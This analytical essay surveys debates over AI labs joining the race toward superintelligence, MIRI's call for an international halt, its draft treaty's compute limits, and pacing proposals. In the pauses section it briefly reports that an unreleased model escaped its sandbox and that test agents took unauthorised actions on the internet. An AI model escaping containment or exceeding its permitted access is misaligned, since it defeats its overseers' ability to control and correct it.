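OpenAI's defenders think other companies would have entered the race sooner or later. Google, Microsoft and Facebook all had the money, and some people who worried about AI in the early 2010s expected a company with no interest in safety to lead. A field led by DeepMind and OpenAI was better than they expected. If OpenAI's defenders are right, its main effect was to start the race earlier. In Yudkowsky's view, that was still a serious harm, because alignment researchers lost years they needed.

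OpenAI also employed leading safety researchers. Christiano worked on alignment there for years, alongside Amodei and Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the inner workings of neural networks. But they could probably have found similar jobs at DeepMind, and all three had left by 2021. Amodei and Olah helped found Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, later left to start Safe Superintelligence, and Musk started an AI company of his own. The case for starting a more careful lab has no obvious stopping point, because anyone who thinks the existing labs are too careless can use it to justify another, as the founders of OpenAI and then Anthropic did.

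A better defence is that OpenAI's products made the danger easier to discuss. Andrew Critch, who once worked at MIRI, argued in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that OpenAI had reduced the risk on balance, because people who used its helpful but fallible products could then talk about AI in concrete terms. He still gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next fifty years. He also warned that people were attacking OpenAI more than other labs because it had been more open, which would teach those labs to say less.

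Yudkowsky's own experience supports Critch. TIME (2023) reports that when he appeared on a podcast in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" and was surprised that people listened. He and Soares recall in the supplement that in 2015, anyone who spoke seriously about extinction got puzzled looks. OpenAI's products helped create the audience for their warning, but also attracted the investment and rivals that made it more urgent.

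The warnings may also have helped create the labs. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, told Mounk that its scientific founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, met at a safety lecture. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, relayed a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen, without endorsing it, that concern about extinction had helped bring about both DeepMind and OpenAI. Yudkowsky had been spreading that concern since the early 2000s, and he and Soares say they spoke to many of the people who now run the labs before those people started. If OpenAI's founders are to blame for effects they did not intend, the people who drew their attention to superintelligence bear some responsibility too, though less, because the founders heard the warning and chose to build anyway.

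### What the founders believed in 2015

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the people who understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies". They write that some people in 2015 already thought aligning a superintelligence might be difficult in the way a rocket launch is, and that none of those people founded OpenAI.

This is too simple, because Legg helped found DeepMind even though he put the risk as high as 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Legg didn't really understand the danger, but if founding a lab counts as proof of that, their claim is true by definition. They are more convincing about how the field's leaders were selected. A founder could joke about the end of the world, as Altman did, and still raise money, while people who called the risk unacceptable met with little sympathy and had no reason to start a company.

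Yudkowsky and Soares also write that when worried parents ask AI researchers why they do this work, the researchers answer that China will otherwise do it first. "But that isn't what they said when OpenAI began," they add. The launch statement supports them, since in it OpenAI contrasted itself with organisations that pursue their own interests, not with a foreign state. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people now use the China argument because it sounds right, whatever first drew them into the field.

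An argument can be sound even if people adopt it late. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 statement that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab stopped tomorrow, Chinese labs could plausibly take the lead within a year. Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger reply is that someone who thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly in his essay.

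### A worked example

Invented numbers make it easier to see what the careful entrant's case depends on. Suppose a careless lab, left to itself, has a 50% chance of causing human extinction. A careful lab then joins. It has a 40% chance of winning the race, and its AI would carry a 30% risk. The overall risk becomes

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%.

The careful lab's entry cuts the risk by 8 percentage points, its chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk between the two labs. But the extra competition can add risk, for example by making both labs skip tests or by leaving less time for alignment research. Entering helps only if competition adds less than 8 points.

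Now suppose the careless lab carries a 97% risk and the careful one 95%, which is closer to MIRI's view. Adding the careful lab lowers the overall risk only from 97% to 96.2%. But this raises the chance of survival from 3% to 3.8%, an increase of about a quarter, so someone sure that nothing could stop the race might still want the careful lab in it.

The calculation changes if governments might halt the race. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will stop everyone, and that humanity is then safe. With the milder numbers, the careful lab could reduce the chance of a halt to about 5%, by lobbying against it or by making the race look respectable, and still leave humanity no worse off. With the numbers closer to MIRI's, the lab would do net harm if it reduced that chance below 19.3%. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same lab,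 even if they all do the arithmetic correctly.

This helps to explain why Yudkowsky sees differences between labs but gives them little weight. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes him calling OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees "noticeably better". He says none of this makes a difference, and that the law should treat all the labs the same way and shut them down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the judgement depends on how hard alignment is. In his view, Anthropic looks great if alignment is difficult but within reach of its methods, but things look grim for everyone if the problem is well beyond those methods.

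### Should one lab stop alone?

In autumn 2026 the debate shifted to labs already in the race. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argued against the idea that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). According to Alexander, SURA's supporters believe that any lab that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals continue, that its employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that a country that takes alignment seriously should restrict AI even if other countries race ahead.

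Scott Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Under Plan C, his fallback, the labs that take alignment seriously build up as long a lead as they can, then pause together just short of superintelligence and "burn the lead" on alignment research. They release their system at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up. Waiting that long lets researchers study AI very close to the dangerous kind. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous, but he can't think of a better one if the world fails to agree on a pause. If the careful labs stop now, or their best people leave, he fears that nobody will be able to carry it out.

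The plan depends on how much can be done during a short lead. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Plan C might leave only that long to solve alignment. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. He would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard for an international deal. It would resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

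Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on the builders, who need "a damn good reason" to keep making something that might kill everyone. He grants what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause may well not happen and that many of the ways humanity could survive depend on Plan C. But he doubts that calls to stop do much damage to that plan, though they might if every careful lab fully obeyed them. In practice he expects reasonable versions to help a little with both plans, and he thinks people clearly raise the alarm when they resign and speak out. Coxon's resignation supports this last point, since it prompted Hubinger's public warning.

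Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause, in which a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if the others do not follow. The lab can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is far easier than negotiating a definition that every company accepts. Alexander's fear that stopping would let careless rivals win the race applies much less to this plan, because the lab never promises to stay out.

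Irving does not think it would be even easier to have each lab promise to pause if the others do. A lab that made such a promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies rarely do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because a lab that has paused must also judge whether the others are following. A pause of several months could use up the lab's whole lead before it found out.

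Labs have already stopped some of their work without an agreement. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment. About two weeks later, Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic then postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this delay, and that six weeks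 was "very substantial" in such a close race.

So a lab can stop for a while even without a guarantee that its rivals will. These pauses are weaker evidence that stopping persuades others to stop. Anthropic paused in September, after OpenAI, but the agents' behaviour gave it a separate reason to do so. All of the pauses were also far shorter than the years that Lifland thinks alignment needs.

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. Plan C sounds much more thoughtful, he writes, but both amount to saying that "we are the good guys" and so should build dangerous AI first. He also cites Alexander's earlier praise of logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence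 works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that racing is like violence because every lab and every country can believe that it is the careful one.

Alexander replied that he also favours mutual agreements, but that failing to get one is no reason to surrender. Ben Pace quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.

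Pace answers with analogies in which the better side is also a threat to everyone. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company works on AI safety while a rival builds a doomsday device. The company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety.

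Both sets of analogies assume an answer to the question in dispute. Ukraine can win a war without destroying itself, so Alexander's comparison works only if a careful lab has a decent chance of building superintelligence safely. Pace's doomsday device will kill people whoever builds it, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about superintelligence made with current methods. The Mexican example also assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and neither a single lab nor an employee deciding whether to resign has that power.

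Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly for stopping everyone. In the supplement, they describe an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger but thinks that if OpenAI shut down, "Google would destroy the world anyway". They offer this as part of the explanation for why people stay, not as an excuse. MIRI also aimed its November 2026 publicity campaign at the public. *rcc's Shortform* (2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that people never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and that the campaign was meant to help them see what they were "being signed up for" and say no.

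## From alignment research to a call for a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It turned to politics about twenty years later.

### Why MIRI gave up on a technical solution

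From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly built a community of people interested in existential risk. In 2013 it moved to "agent foundations", theoretical research on how an ideal reasoning system would work, and in 2017 it moved to projects that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

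On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI had adopted a "death with dignity" strategy. He argued that humanity would almost certainly not survive, so people should try to improve its odds, even if only slightly, and should not comfort themselves with assumptions they had no reason to believe. Because of the date, readers were unsure how seriously to take the post, and some read it as surrender.

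In January 2024, MIRI formally changed its strategy, putting policy and communications above research. Its top priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from careless or malicious users. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of its researchers expected human-level AI within ten years.

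After the release of ChatGPT, the public had also been more receptive to the warning than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but considered every other plan even less likely to succeed.

One MIRI staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI could contribute most through research. The dissenter thought solid technical evidence could persuade lab leaders and government advisers within one to three years, while large-scale regulation probably could not pass that soon. Lab chief executives have since called for a slowdown, though mostly after their own models misbehaved. That timing fits the dissenter's view at least as well as MIRI's.

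### What Yudkowsky asked for in TIME

TIME published Yudkowsky's essay on 29 March 2023. He was responding to an open letter whose signatories asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He respected them and thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought they understated the danger and asked for too little. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and he thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years.

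Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that labs use to train models. They would cap the amount of computation used to train a model and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold. He would have liked an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it if it complicated matters at all. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

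The essay was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. There is less evidence about how it changed readers' minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate AI risk, measured its effect on readers and thought the results fairly good. A commenter on *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough. We need to shut it all*, an online discussion of the essay, described showing it to four friends outside the field. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but still favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the essay overwrought but agreed that AI needed safeguards. This tiny sample does not show whether the mention of airstrikes made the rest of the message more or less persuasive.

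### Nuclear risk and the use of force

Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that allied nuclear powers should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. Some readers thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

Yudkowsky did not call for a nuclear first strike. Two days later he explained that he meant an attack with conventional weapons, carried out even if the country that owned the data centre threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also wanted the allies to announce their policy well in advance, because he thinks uncertainty about what countries would fight over helped cause both world wars. But he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear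 war, and critics who object to that ranking have understood him correctly.

He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that threatening to bomb a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. He said he had mentioned force because every law and treaty ultimately depends on it, and readers should know the downside of his proposal. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

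One commenter in the online discussion granted that the plan makes sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of doom above 99%. But they called it "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the chance below 20%, because it risks a nuclear war to prevent something that probably won't happen. Others replied that countries might also use force against a state that openly defied the Biological Weapons Convention. They pointed out that Israel bombed Osirak, and a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007, without starting a war. Another commenter observed that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country that had no nuclear weapons. Those strikes are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in Russia or China.

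The case for bombing a data centre depends on the risk from that data centre rather than on a person's overall p(doom), because the strike removes only that risk. Suppose the data centre has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and bombing it carries a 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The strike would reduce expected deaths from 5% of the population to 2%. If the data centre's own risk were only 1%, the strike would double expected deaths. Someone with a moderate p(doom) could therefore support bombing a project on the verge of superintelligence, while someone nearly certain of doom could oppose bombing one that was years away from it. Governments would have to know how close a project was, and Yudkowsky himself wrote that a lab might cross a critical line without noticing.

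### The draft treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares later turned these demands into treaty language in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of their book's online supplement. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its own version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets nearly the same limits but puts different countries in charge. The first draft proposes a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, which would decide most questions by majority vote. The later draft starts with only the United States and China, which must decide unanimously, and other countries join afterwards.

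Unanimity would make it easier for both powers to sign, since neither could be outvoted. But according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council must approve short-notice inspections, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country also monitor the other with its own intelligence services.

| Activity | Rule in the 2025 draft |
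|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² operations but below those limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

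GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the ban would begin at less than a tenth of that compute. Companies could keep running the models they already have. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule on clusters would affect well-funded university laboratories but hardly any private individuals.

The limits on chips and on training work together. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which training is banned. Anyone who wanted to break the ban sooner would need a bigger cluster, which is harder to hide.

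Inspectors can follow the chips because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips, since nobody yet has a reliable way to check remotely what a chip is doing.

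The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Companies could still develop specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

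If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. They would have to limit harm to bystanders, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the project stopped. These terms keep the airstrike from the TIME essay but put conditions on it. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

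### What would end the halt

Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as necessary, potentially for decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of successful results and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. They leave the exact conditions open, so governments could argue for years over whether researchers agree enough.

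Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity, at its present level of ability, should not try to align superintelligence. They would use the halt to make people more intelligent, for example through "uploading" (copying a human brain into a computer), and leave alignment to these smarter people. Soares thinks officials could recognise success at this more easily than they could judge when an AI is safe. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, because it says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Its staff disagree about how promising human enhancement is.

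Critics reply that uploading may be many decades away, and that a kind person given vastly more power could still cause a catastrophe by accident. An uploaded human would probably think more like other humans than an AI would, which is an advantage. But a plan that depends on uploading needs a halt that lasts through many changes of government, which would be far harder to carry out than a pause of five or ten years.

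### Pacing instead of stopping

By 2026, many people inside the labs wanted a way to slow down. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported on their open letter in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), now has 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason resembles one Yudkowsky gave in 2023, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

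MIRI could support most of this as a first step. In *AI governance to avoid extinction*, it prefers a plan that begins with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, followed by a halt. Many of the same tools would serve both purposes, so MIRI and the signatories disagree mainly about how to use them.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs should build AI but that "building it too fast is reckless". He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a lab can be reckless, but disagrees about when. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

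Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as a lab's employees. He also proposes that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now, though it may lengthen the period.

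Lifland and his colleagues have estimated how much time these measures would gain. In their model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next model by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. These figures are very uncertain, but even the longest delay, five months, is far shorter than Lifland wants.

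Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The analogy assumes that a cliff is close by, which Amodei disputes. But Amodei doesn't argue much for his optimism either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

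Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning. The laws Amodei is asking for would partly address this concern. Until governments pass them, Anthropic sets its own waiting period, which is less than a quarter as long as the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone.

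### Could a halt work?

A halt would have to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues, like Amodei, think the United States leads China by a matter of months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI's governance team answers that not every country has to sign, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter or detect most attempts by outsiders to build advanced AI.

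Cheating by a member is harder to prevent. The draft lets countries keep their existing chips, under inspection, so a government that threw out the inspectors could start training quickly. If the coalition destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the weaker version because they thought countries were more likely to accept it and because it keeps today's AI available.

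Better algorithms are a bigger problem. The compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After four years at that rate, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take 81 times fewer, and the sixteen chips that would now need four years could finish in about 18 days. The draft restricts research for this reason, but governments can't count ideas the way they count chips. A single invention can also undo years of controls. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

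Scher and colleagues also assumed that AI could not yet do much of the work of AI research. If developers have already trained a system that can, they say, limits on training are not enough, and governments must also control how people run existing models, which is far more intrusive. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still judged the proposal technically sufficient "if implemented today" when a conference published it in July, but warned that further advances could weaken it. Their warning is a reason to act soon, but also to doubt that the 2025 draft would still be strong enough.

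The treaty would give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computing, and Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever first builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps a group of ten people or fewer, might hold unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is coming soon, but much less so to someone who thinks it is far off or that laws like Amodei's could keep the labs in check with less surveillance.

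More people would also die during the halt if superintelligence could cure most diseases. By the calculation for Bostrom's argument, a year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, so a 20-year halt would have to cut it by 15 points. That reduction is easy to justify at MIRI's odds but impossible for someone who starts from 10%, even though Scher and colleagues say a 10% risk should be enough to motivate a halt. They could answer, as Häggström answers Bostrom, that the calculation leaves out future generations, or that a shorter halt would be enough at 10%. Specialised medical AI, which the draft allows, would also save some of the lives.

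No version of the treaty can work unless the United States and China want it, and Scher and colleagues say neither is worried enough yet. MIRI therefore suggests starting with smaller steps, such as direct lines between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs, before the two countries negotiate limits. In September 2026, around the time of a state visit, the White House announced a similar measure, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it and wants more cooperation on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions help preserve the American lead, which the United States would have to give up under MIRI's treaty.
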